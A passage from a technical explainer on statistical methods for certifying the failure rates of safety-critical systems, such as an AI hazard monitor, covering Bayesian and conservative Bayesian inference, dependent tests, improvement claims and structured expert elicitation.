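| Normal curve | 82.6% | 16.6% | 90.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The normal-curve interval performs so badly in the worst case because it has zero width when a system makes no mistakes. A system that fails 2% of the time has an 82% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly. Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the test results, have the same weakness, and their coverage averaged 82.5%.

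Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for general use, preferring it to the Jeffreys interval mainly to keep the package's methods frequentist. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson's to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide. That is reasonable for comparing language models, but the worst case matters more than the average for a safety claim, and only Clopper-Pearson kept its coverage at 95% throughout.

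Both studies also measured two-sided intervals, which can be wrong by being too high or too low. A certifier cares mainly about an upper limit that is too low, and good average coverage in a two-sided study does not rule this out. For example, in tests of 3,000 hazards, the Jeffreys 95% upper limit is too low about 15% of the time for a monitor that misses just over 0.64 in 1,000. This is because the monitor has about a 15% chance of missing none of the 3,000 hazards, and a test with no misses gives an upper limit of 0.64 in 1,000.

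### Sharing information across tasks

A system often does several related tasks, with plenty of data on some and little on others. The assessor can estimate each task separately, which wastes information, or combine all the results, which hides differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise known as partial pooling. HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for analysing AI evaluations, uses models of this kind. In a simple version, the number of correct answers y_j among n_j questions in domain j follows

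$$y_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j), \qquad \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

Here p_j is the accuracy in domain j, μ is the typical level across domains and σ measures how much the domains differ. The model estimates all of these together. If the domains are alike, σ is small and the estimate for a domain with few questions relies heavily on data from the others. If they differ greatly, σ is large and each domain's estimate depends mostly on its own data.

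Luettgau and colleagues applied such a model to results from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated an accuracy of 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most tested reasoning, whereas the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. Either figure would match accuracy in real use only if its weighting of coding and reasoning matched the mix of questions the system receives in operation.

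The example also shows that a prior on σ can carry a strong assumption. This one implies that the odds of a correct answer in two domains will usually differ by less than about a third, although Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative. The actual odds differed almost sixfold, but thousands of questions provided enough data to outweigh the prior.

A hazard monitor tested on 2,700 daytime hazards and 300 at night would not have that protection. If it missed none, the results could not show how much day and night differ, so the prior on σ would determine how strongly the daytime results affect the night estimate. A prior as narrow as the one in the example would keep the estimated night miss rate close to the day rate, although 300 clean results on their own cannot rule out a night rate of 9 in 1,000. For rare failures, the assessor should therefore try much wider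 priors on σ and report the night result separately.

Hierarchical models are more useful when the data include failures. Luettgau and colleagues also studied GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each task. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1. A model that let the chance of success vary from task to task predicted the results better than one that did not. Using it would also reduce the risk of counting ten attempts at one task as ten independent pieces of evidence.

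### The developer's choice of prior

In case B, a developer can turn a failure into a pass by choosing the prior. Luettgau and colleagues defend Bayesian analysis against the general charge of subjectivity by arguing that the analyst has to state the prior openly, so others can criticise it. Openness helps only if the certifier can tell whether the developer tried several priors and reported the most favourable. The developer should therefore register the prior, its source and any discount before the test, along with the target and the confidence level.

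The certifier can then ask for a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other defensible priors. In case A the monitor passes with all three priors in the table, though only just with the uniform one. In case B approval requires a weight of at least 17.4% on the old results, so the certifier can concentrate on whether the evidence supports that weight.

A third safeguard is to calculate how often the procedure would approve a bad monitor. With the prior from the previous version, a monitor passes if it misses at most one of 3,000 test hazards. A monitor whose true miss rate is right at the acceptable limit would pass 20% of the time, compared with 5% under the frequentist rule. If the prior is accurate, monitors this bad are uncommon, and only about 2% of those approved would fail to meet the target. If retraining has made the monitor worse, the 20% figure is a better guide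 to the risk of approving a bad one.

The check should also cover the rule for ending the test. The posterior depends only on the prior and the counts of misses and detections, so it is the same whether the developer fixed the test's length in advance or kept going until the monitor passed. But repeatedly extending the test raises the chance of approving a bad monitor, under a Bayesian rule just as under a frequentist one.

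A certifier could insist that a monitor whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit pass no more than 5% of the time, whatever the prior. With 3,000 hazards, the monitor would again have to catch every one, and the 10,000 earlier results would make no difference. To benefit from a prior, the certifier has to accept a higher error rate if the prior is wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has issued guidance on Bayesian methods, faces the same choice when a company wants to use earlier evidence to shorten a clinical trial.

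## Can a Bayesian claim rest on only part of a prior?

A full prior gives a probability to every range of failure probabilities, which is more than most assessors can justify. Suppose an assessor has good reason to be 90% confident that the hazard monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000, and has no other information. A beta prior with a = 1 and a second parameter of about 23,000 matches that belief. But under this prior, the chance that the monitor misses more than 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 10 billion, so the monitor would pass before anyone had tested it. The assessor has no evidence for that figure, which comes entirely from the shape of the beta distribution.

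Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses whichever prior gives the least confidence after the test, among those that fit the assessor's justified beliefs. If that prior gives 95% confidence, every other prior that fits those beliefs gives at least 95%.

### Finding the worst prior

Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and let b be the limit the developer wants to claim. For the hazard monitor, θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and b = 0.001.

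A sceptic who accepts the assessor's belief, but otherwise wants the lowest possible confidence, would place the whole of θ exactly at ε. Of all the values up to ε, that one makes a clean test least likely, so it gains least from one. The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and b would count in favour of the claim, so the sceptic puts all of it above b. It goes as close to b as possible, because a clean test does least to rule out those values. The prior now has only two points, and Bayes' theorem gives the least posterior confidence after n hazards without a miss:

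$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

In case A (no misses in 3,000 hazards), the test multiplies the odds that the monitor is good enough by about 14.9. Prior confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which the test raises to about 134 to 1, or 99.3% confidence.

| Prior confidence θ in 1 in 10,000 | Least confidence in 1 in 1,000, case A | Clean hazards needed for 95% |
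|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 5,710 |

The frequentist method needs 2,995 clean hazards regardless of prior beliefs. CBI needs fewer if θ is above about 56%, and more if it is below.

The gap between ε and b also matters. If ε equals b, the two points of the worst prior practically coincide, the powers in the formula cancel and C equals θ, however long the test. Clean results cannot distinguish a monitor exactly at the limit from one only negligibly above it. For case A to pass, the assessor needs prior confidence of 56% in a limit of 1 in 10,000, 81% in a limit of 1 in 2,000, or 95% in the target of 1 in 1,000 itself. Testing also cannot support any claim stricter than ε, because the sceptic can always suppose that the monitor is no better than ε.

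The worst prior also depends on the question. With θ = 0.5, the chance of missing the next hazard is about 1.6 in 10,000 under the prior that gives the least confidence in case A, but 1.9 in 10,000 under another prior that fits the same belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior for one question to answer another will be too optimistic.

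### A test with a miss

Early versions of CBI covered only tests without failures. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to tests with a few failures, and the extension requires the assessor to state another belief.

In case B the monitor missed one of 3,000 hazards. If the assessor has said only that the failure probability is probably at most 1 in 10,000, the sceptic can suppose that any monitor meeting that bound never misses. The one miss then proves that this monitor does not meet the bound, and confidence in the claim falls to zero. To prevent this, the assessor has to justify a lower limit on the failure probability of any monitor of this kind. The sceptic then places θ at that limit instead of at zero.

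| Lower limit on the failure probability | Least confidence in case B (θ = 90%) | Hazards needed for 95% with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No number is enough |
| 1 in a billion | 0.02% | about 14,560 |
| 1 in a million | 15% | 7,660 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 64% | 5,405 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | 3,388 |

Case B fails with every lower limit in the table. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the test cuts the assessor's confidence in the target from at least 90% to as little as 64%. Making the limit ten times smaller adds only about 2,300 hazards to the test, because the number required varies with the logarithm of the limit.

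Evidence for a lower limit can come from causes of failure that better software would not remove, such as a blocked camera. Zhao and colleagues use 1 in 10^15 per mile for self-driving cars, because tyres and engines can fail. Salako and Muhammad suggest looking at the best results that comparable classifiers have achieved, and advise lowering the limit, to zero if necessary, when the assessor is unwilling to rule out a better system. Developers have an odd incentive to argue that their monitor could not possibly be very good, because this makes a miss count for less.

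### How much driving prior knowledge can save

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. The frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, based on the 2013 US figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They supposed that the manufacturer had aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and asked how much it would help to be confident beforehand that the car met this goal.

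The requirement falls to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and rises to 476 million with 10%. Under this formula, prior knowledge reduces the mileage only if the assessor is at least about 49% confident that the goal has been met. The reduction is easier to achieve for less demanding jobs. A vehicle for restricted industrial sites, with a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 miles and a goal of 1 in 10,000, would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles with 90% prior confidence.

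Justifying 90% confidence that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver would take very strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues hope to get most of it from verifying a simple safety subsystem, but they accept that it is still an open question how to support beliefs this strong.

A single death eliminates the saving. By the same formula, a car that had reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles and then caused a death would need about 1.56 billion miles in total to regain it, compared with about 435 million under a uniform prior. The gap is even wider in an example with 43 deaths, where the claim is a death rate 20% below the human one. The uniform prior needs 6.4 billion miles and CBI needs 78.9 billion. The CBI figure seems excessive, since 43 deaths are enough to estimate a death rate fairly well without any prior. CBI requires so many miles because the sceptic may still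 suppose that a good car causes one death in 10^15 miles, a rate that makes 43 deaths almost impossible.

### When clean results lower confidence

The formula for C assumes that each hazard is an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for an assessor who doubts this. In their model, the chance of a failure depends on whether the system failed on the previous demand. Results are positively dependent if a failure makes another failure more likely. A success then also makes another success more likely.

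Let δ be the assessor's prior probability that results are positively dependent, and suppose it is no larger than 1 − θ. The model also allows for negative dependence, but that makes almost no difference to a clean test. Leaving it out, the least confidence after n clean results is very nearly

$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\delta)(1-b)^n+\delta(1-b)}$$

The last term describes a monitor that is slightly worse than the limit and whose results are all alike, so that one success guarantees the rest. This could happen if every hazard in the test was easy, or if a scoring fault hid the misses. This term stays the same as the test gets longer, but the term for a good monitor shrinks, because even a monitor that misses only 1 hazard in 10,000 is unlikely to detect 30,000 in a row.

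| Prior probability δ of positive dependence | Least confidence after 3,000 clean hazards | After 30,000 clean hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 47.3% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 31.0% |

Case A passes only if δ is below about 3.2%. With δ at 1%, confidence peaks at 98.1% after about 4,400 hazards handled without a failure. It then falls, dropping below 95% after about 15,600, because each further success makes the sceptic more suspicious of the test.

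Salako and Zhao found that small doubts about whether tests are independent can have very large effects. In one example with 100,000 failure-free tests, the 99% bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests are certain to be independent. A prior probability of 0.35% that they are positively dependent raises the bound to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher.

Tests without failures cannot undermine confidence in this way if the system might be free of faults, because a fault-free system would pass a test of any length. With θ = 0.9 for a failure probability of exactly zero and δ = 1%, confidence keeps rising towards 98.9%. Salako and Zhao give the example of protection software for a nuclear reactor, which may be simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it has no faults, whereas nobody could be that confident about a neural network that detects people.

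A few failures can also help. If a monitor misses one hazard and then detects thousands, this rules out the sceptic's best explanation, that its results are all alike. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required. But if the failures are isolated and δ is at least as large as θ, the least confidence stays at zero however long the test continues.

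The possible loss of confidence is not a good reason for a developer to stop testing early. The monitor is no worse after 30,000 clean hazards than after 3,000, but poor test design has become a more plausible explanation of the results. More testing of the same kind cannot rule that out. The developer can do so by checking the scoring with a separate sensor, or by planting hazards that the monitor is known to miss and confirming that the test records the misses.

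### Logs that leave out the type of failure

The analysis also depends on what the log records about each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a vehicle's safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most about 1 decision in 10 billion, and reaches 95% confidence in a weaker claim after a run without failures. The monitor then fails once, and they calculate how many more correct decisions would bring the assessor back to 95%.

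If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions is enough to get back to 95% confidence. If the log records that the failure was a missed hazard, recovery depends on which lower limits the assessor has justified. An assessor who has justified a lower limit only for the two kinds of failure together can never get back to 95%, because the sceptic may suppose that a good monitor produces false alarms but never misses a hazard, so that one miss proves this monitor is not good. An assessor with a separate lower limit for each kind of failure can recover, but slowly. After an initial run of about 900 billion correct decisions, recovery takes about 10 trillion more, roughly 1,000 times the number required when the log omits the type of failure.

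So an assessor who knows less about the failure ends up more confident, which cannot be right. CBI guarantees a cautious answer only for the data and statistical model the assessor uses. To restore caution, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the least confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest. For a log with four unlabelled failures, that means five calculations, one for each possible number of missed hazards from zero to four.

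The hazard monitor's target covers only misses, but an assessor could divide those too, such as into day and night misses. With each division, the sceptic can point to another kind of failure that a good monitor might never produce, and another lower limit is needed. A certifier would therefore need to fix the categories on safety grounds before the test, or the result would depend on how finely the assessor chose to divide the failures.

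### From an old version to an improved one

IEC 61508 accepts operating experience as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this discards useful evidence, because small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They replace the rule with a stated confidence, φ, that the new system is no worse than the old one.

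A developer can support φ by fixing known faults or by adding an independent device that can stop the machine when the monitor does not. A test that deliberately overrepresents difficult hazards also supports φ, since the system should do no worse in ordinary use. None of these arguments is certain, because repairs can introduce faults and testers can be wrong about which hazards are difficult. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse.

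Suppose the old version passed n_A hazards without a miss and the new one has passed n_B. The assessor has confidence θ that the old version's failure probability is at most ε. If θ and φ add up to more than 1, and the old version might be perfect, the formula of Zhao and colleagues becomes

$$C=\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-b)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-b)^{n_B}}$$

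The three terms in the denominator stand for three possibilities: both versions are good, both are slightly worse than the limit, or the old one was perfect and the new one is slightly worse than the limit.

For example, the developer might retrain the monitor after the clean test in case A. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 99%, the assessor can be at least 97.8% confident in the new version without testing it. With φ = 95%, the new version must detect 562 hazards without a miss to reach 95% confidence. With φ = 80%, it must detect about 2,240, far more than the 830 that would be enough if the assessor ignored the old version and had 90% confidence in the new one. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, the new one needs about 19 million clean miles if φ is 99% and about 170 million if it is 80%.

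The two calculations in the last comparison start from different beliefs, which explains the apparent paradox. In one, the assessor is 90% confident that the new version meets the stricter limit, while in the other the assessor knows only that it is probably no worse than a version that does. An assessor with grounds for both beliefs should use both, and Salako and colleagues show that this raises confidence noticeably.

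A longer failure-free record for the old version can also lower confidence in the new one. If the old monitor had detected 30,000 hazards without a miss instead of 3,000, confidence in an untested replacement with φ = 99% would fall from 97.8% to 81.6%. The longer record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and the sceptic may suppose that this is exactly the case in which the new one is worse. In Salako and colleagues' examples for a claim of 1 failure in 100 million demands, confidence in the new system peaked when the old one had completed about 460 to 530 million. The peak came latest when the assessor had prior confidence in the stricter limit only for the old system.

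For an AI system, the weak point is φ. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can improve overall without every update being an improvement, especially if it relies heavily on machine learning. To claim a φ of 99% for a retrained model, a developer would need a record of many earlier retrainings, hardly any of which increased the miss rate.

### Claims about a limited period

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how likely a system is to get through a definite period, such as the next year, without an accident. This is easier to show than the failure probability, which a certifier may not need to know. It can justify a small deployment that then produces the evidence for a larger one.

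In the simplest version, the assessor states only a probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous faults and will never fail. After n clean demands, the least probability that it will also complete the next m without a failure is

$$\min_{0\le z\le 1}\ \frac{P_0+(1-P_0)\,z^{\,1+m/n}}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,z}$$

where z is the chance that a faulty system would have passed the first n demands. The result depends only on P₀ and on the ratio of future to past operation. With P₀ = 0.92, a system can run for another five times as long as it already has, with at least 95% confidence that nothing will go wrong. If P₀ is only 0.5, the same confidence covers another fifth of its past operation.

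Bishop and colleagues call this future period the confidence horizon. It shrinks in calendar time as a fleet grows. With P₀ = 0.92 and a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident justify ten more months of operation. If vehicles join at a steady rate, the horizon is about 1.45 times the accident-free period so far, because more vehicles use up the permitted amount of operation faster. In one example, an operator runs five vehicles in a mine or factory for two years and then adds ten a month. The horizon immediately falls to 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could use such figures to decide how fast a fleet may expand.

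A substantial P₀ is plausible only for simple devices in controlled surroundings, such as one that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle. For machine learning, Bishop and colleagues propose replacing "never fails" with a very low failure probability, which works if the period is short enough. For the hazard monitor in case A, with 90% prior confidence in at most 1 miss in 10,000, the worst prior gives at least a 98.9% chance of detecting all of the next 100 hazards, while a uniform prior gives 96.8%. At one hazard per machine per year, 100 hazards correspond to 100 machines running for a year.

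The claim holds only while the system and its surroundings stay the same, so an update or a move to a new kind of site interrupts it. A single accident also invalidates it. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be a serious warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the method does not yet include a way to continue after the first one. It also leaves open whether it is fair for people near the first machines to bear the risk so that others can have more confidence later.

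### Is the method too pessimistic?

Some of the worst priors seem implausible. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the idea that a nearly perfect old system makes its replacement inadequate, since experience gives no reason to believe it. They reply that a strange prior is a reason to recheck the inputs. The assessor may have made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities, or left out something relevant that they know. The strange prior may also be an extreme form of a reasonable one, in which case the assessor is not justified in excluding it just because the result is unwelcome.

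That reply is sound, but it also lets a developer who dislikes a result add beliefs until the system passes. Salako and colleagues call it "unethical and dangerous" to choose whichever form of belief gives the best answer. As with any prior, the developer should state each added belief, and the evidence for it, before the test.

For a failure-free, independent test of an unchanged system, CBI can be less pessimistic than the frequentist method, requiring 830 hazards instead of 2,995. It becomes severely pessimistic after a failure, a change to the system or a doubt about independence. The result then often depends on quantities that nobody can measure well, such as a lower limit of 1 in 10^15 or a 1% chance that the tests are dependent. In those cases, a low confidence figure is more useful for identifying missing evidence than for estimating how safe the system is.

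The more serious objection is that the inputs are still judgements. CBI replaces a whole curve with two or three numbers, but the verdict can depend on those numbers. Case A passes with θ = 90% and fails with θ = 50%. Worse, θ here concerns a limit ten times stricter than the one the developer wants to claim. Establishing that stricter limit would take ten times as much testing.

The support for θ must therefore come from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest finding the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved as good as intended, and then reducing that share to allow for weaknesses in the data. Few developers of AI monitors have such a record. A simple backup, such as a pressure mat that stops the machine, is easier to verify, but the claim then covers the monitor and the mat together and provides little evidence about the AI alone.

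An assessor can make the judgement easier to check by calculating the lowest θ that still meets the target. Case A reaches 95% as long as θ is at least 56%, if the hazards are independent. The certifier then only has to agree that people who know the monitor well have good reason to be more than 56% confident that it misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000, not that 90% is the right figure.

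## How does structured elicitation turn expert opinion into probabilities?

A certifier who accepts a prior belief, such as 56% confidence that the hazard monitor misses at most 1 hazard in 10,000, needs to know where the number came from. If one assessor thought about the design and wrote down "56%", nobody else can tell what evidence the assessor used, whether a colleague would have said 30%, or which conditions the figure covers. Structured elicitation replaces this private judgement with a documented procedure that others can check. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used one to help set a safe daily intake of sodium when the evidence was limited, and Turck, Castenmiller and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Dietary reference values for sodium* as "systematic, documented and reviewable".

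### What makes a judgement structured

The organisers start by defining a quantity so exactly that somebody could in principle measure it. "How well does the monitor cope with fog?" is too vague, because one expert may picture a light mist and another a night when nobody can see the machine. "The share of hazards the monitor misses when visibility is between 50 and 200 metres" is much harder to misunderstand. The quantity must also be a matter of fact, such as a miss rate, because deciding whether that rate is acceptable is the certifier's job.

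*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* recommends a panel of about four to eight people. They need to know the subject and be able to express that knowledge, and its limits, in numbers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) treat these as separate skills in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. An engineer can understand cameras thoroughly and still give poor probabilities. Years of experience and publication records help organisers find candidates but are weak guides to who will judge well, according to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026). The people who know the hazard monitor best probably work for its developer, so the panel also needs outsiders, and the record should list every member's interests.

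All the experts receive the same evidence file, because people judge an event more probable when examples come easily to mind. An engineer who once investigated a dramatic failure in fog may give too little weight to a year of uneventful records. The experts also need training in probability. When EFSA first tried one elicitation method by email, the answers showed that experts had either not read or not understood the written instructions.

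Each expert then writes down an estimate privately, before junior members can defer to senior ones. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* describes an experiment in which about 180 people gave the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Half answered the 8 million question first, and on average they gave higher probabilities for both questions than the other half did. Facilitators therefore try not to suggest numbers early on.

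Finally, the organisers record the experts' reasons and combine the estimates using a rule they chose in advance. Jiang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends registering the plan before an elicitation begins, just as a developer should register a prior before a test.

### SHELF: the view of an impartial observer

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, combines opinions through discussion. A typical workshop goes like this:

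1. The experts agree on the definition of the quantity and review the evidence file.
2. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit. The facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside these limits. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.
3. Each expert gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts.
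4. The facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them all to the group. The experts explain their differences, referring to the evidence file where possible.
5. The group agrees on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the estimates and hearing the discussion. The facilitator names three values and asks what probability this observer would give to the quantity lying above or below each.
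6. The facilitator fits a distribution to the group's answers and checks its implications with the experts.

SHELF uses quartiles because people find extreme percentiles hard to judge. In another experiment in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, participants imagined driving a customer to an airport. Some first gave a journey time they were 95% sure would be long enough, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" would be long enough. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average, as if the two phrases meant the same thing.

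Experts rarely end a discussion with identical beliefs, and a forced consensus might represent nobody's view. They can more easily agree on what an impartial observer of the discussion would conclude. Asking them for probabilities in the second round, instead of medians again, discourages them from bargaining over a middle number.

Discussion lets experts correct each other, but it can also make a group too confident. The facilitator should therefore challenge a final distribution that is much narrower than the spread of the private estimates, and record the challenge. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports a failure to record a challenge in a 2014 workshop on long-term illness among people over 85. The group gave a probability of 20% to an event that only one of the five experts had privately put below 25%. The facilitator questioned the figure and the experts had reasons for it, but without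 a record of the exchange, a reader cannot tell whether the figure is defensible.

### Cooke's Classical Model: weights from known answers

In Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the analyst combines the experts' separate estimates without requiring them to agree, and gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The test consists of seed questions, which *Elicitation in the Classical Model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) describes as questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or will know, but the experts do not.

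For each question, an expert usually gives three values: one with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and one with a 95% chance of being too high. These divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into these ranges, from lowest to highest. The table shows the results for two invented experts on ten seed questions.

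| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Expected number in ten | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5% value and the median | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the median and the 95% value | 0.45 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The analyst measures the mismatch between the actual shares s and the expected shares p over N questions. For Expert 1 this is

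$$2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}=20\left(0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}\right)\approx 3.56$$

The calibration score is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, though this is only an approximation with so few questions. Expert 1 scores 0.31. Expert 2 scores 0.014, because five true values fell outside the 90% ranges when only one was expected. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect match would require fractional numbers of true values in the ranges.

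An expert could achieve good calibration with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score. For one question it is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

where r_k is the width of each range as a share of the whole scale. The scale covers every expert's values and the true answer, usually with an extra 10% at each end. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 and Expert 1 answers 20, 40 and 70. The information score is 0.39. Expert 2 has the same median but is twice as precise, answering 30, 40 and 55, and scores 0.97.

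The analyst averages this score over all the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight:

$$w \propto \text{calibration} \times \text{information}, \quad \text{or } 0 \text{ if calibration is below a cut-off}$$

If those answers are typical of all ten questions, the products are about 0.122 and 0.014, so Expert 1 gets 90% of the weight and Expert 2 gets 10%. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so information scores affect the weights mainly when experts have similar calibration. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains that the analyst scores the combined distribution on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and chooses the cut-off that gives the highest score. A cut-off above 0.014 would remove Expert 2.

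Ten questions are little evidence for such a large difference in weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

The score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all ten concern the same foggy winter, one unusual season can push every answer into the same outer range. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that the usual score could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts in a test meant to reject 5%. To a first approximation, the correction replaces N with the effective number of independent questions. If the ten questions are worth only five, Expert 2's calibration score rises from 0.014 to 0.15, and their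 share of the weight from 10% to 38%. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones.

### IDEA: two private rounds with a discussion between them

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarises the Delphi method as repeated rounds of estimates with anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a two-round version of Delphi. Experts can take part in IDEA by email or video call, which makes it cheaper than a workshop.

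In the first round, each expert investigates the question and answers it privately in four parts:

- the lowest plausible value
- the highest plausible value
- a best estimate
- how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

The order encourages experts to think about extreme outcomes before they settle on a best estimate. Letting them choose their own confidence level also reduces overconfidence, according to research cited in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues.

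The analyst then puts everyone's ranges on the same footing. If B is the best estimate, L and U are the limits, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, the adjusted limits are

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C} \qquad\text{and}\qquad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

An expert might say that the monitor misses between 2 and 14 times as many hazards in fog, with a best estimate of 5, and be 60% confident in that range. To compare experts, the analyst linearly rescales their ranges to a common confidence level. At 80%, this range becomes 1 to 17. The rescaling is crude and can give impossible values, which the analyst cuts off. Experts who disagree with the adjusted range can change it in the second round.

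The experts next see each other's estimates under code names and discuss them to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach a consensus. Each expert then gives a second private estimate. The analyst usually averages the lowest, best and highest values separately across experts, giving each expert equal weight.

Hemming and colleagues give an example from the Great Barrier Reef, where experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef. All but one gave a best estimate of 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that it raised the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. One extreme answer can easily distort a plain average, but discussion can lead experts to correct it.

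The standard IDEA questions do not produce a complete probability distribution. They do not specify whether a best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value, so an analyst who wants a distribution has to make extra assumptions and should explain those assumptions to the experts.

### Estimating the monitor's miss rate in fog

Suppose none of the 3,000 test hazards occurred in fog, but the customer's site is sometimes foggy. Asking directly for the miss rate in fog would mix two uncertainties: how good the monitor is in general and how much worse fog makes it. The organisers can separate them by writing

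$$p_{\text{fog}} = R \times p_{\text{tested}}$$

and asking only about R, the ratio of the two miss rates. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* calls this kind of rewriting elaboration. It helps only if the experts' beliefs about R would not change if they learned the tested miss rate, which the facilitator should check.

Four invented experts privately give these quartiles for R:

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Probability that R is above 10 |
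|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera engineer | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 | under 0.1% |
| Machine learning engineer | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 2% |
| Site manager | 3 | 6 | 12 | 31% |
| Accident investigator | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75% |

The last column comes from fitting a lognormal distribution to each row. A lognormal suits a ratio because it allows only positive values and has a long upper tail. The logarithm of R then has mean ln(M), where M is the median, and standard deviation ln(Q₃/M)/0.674, where Q₃ is the upper quartile. These answers fit the distribution exactly, but real answers seldom do, so software finds the closest curve.

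The analyst can now combine the four distributions in different ways. Averaging probabilities means taking each possible value of R and averaging the experts' probabilities of being below it. Averaging quantiles means taking each probability, such as 95%, and averaging the values the experts attach to it. With k experts, the two rules are

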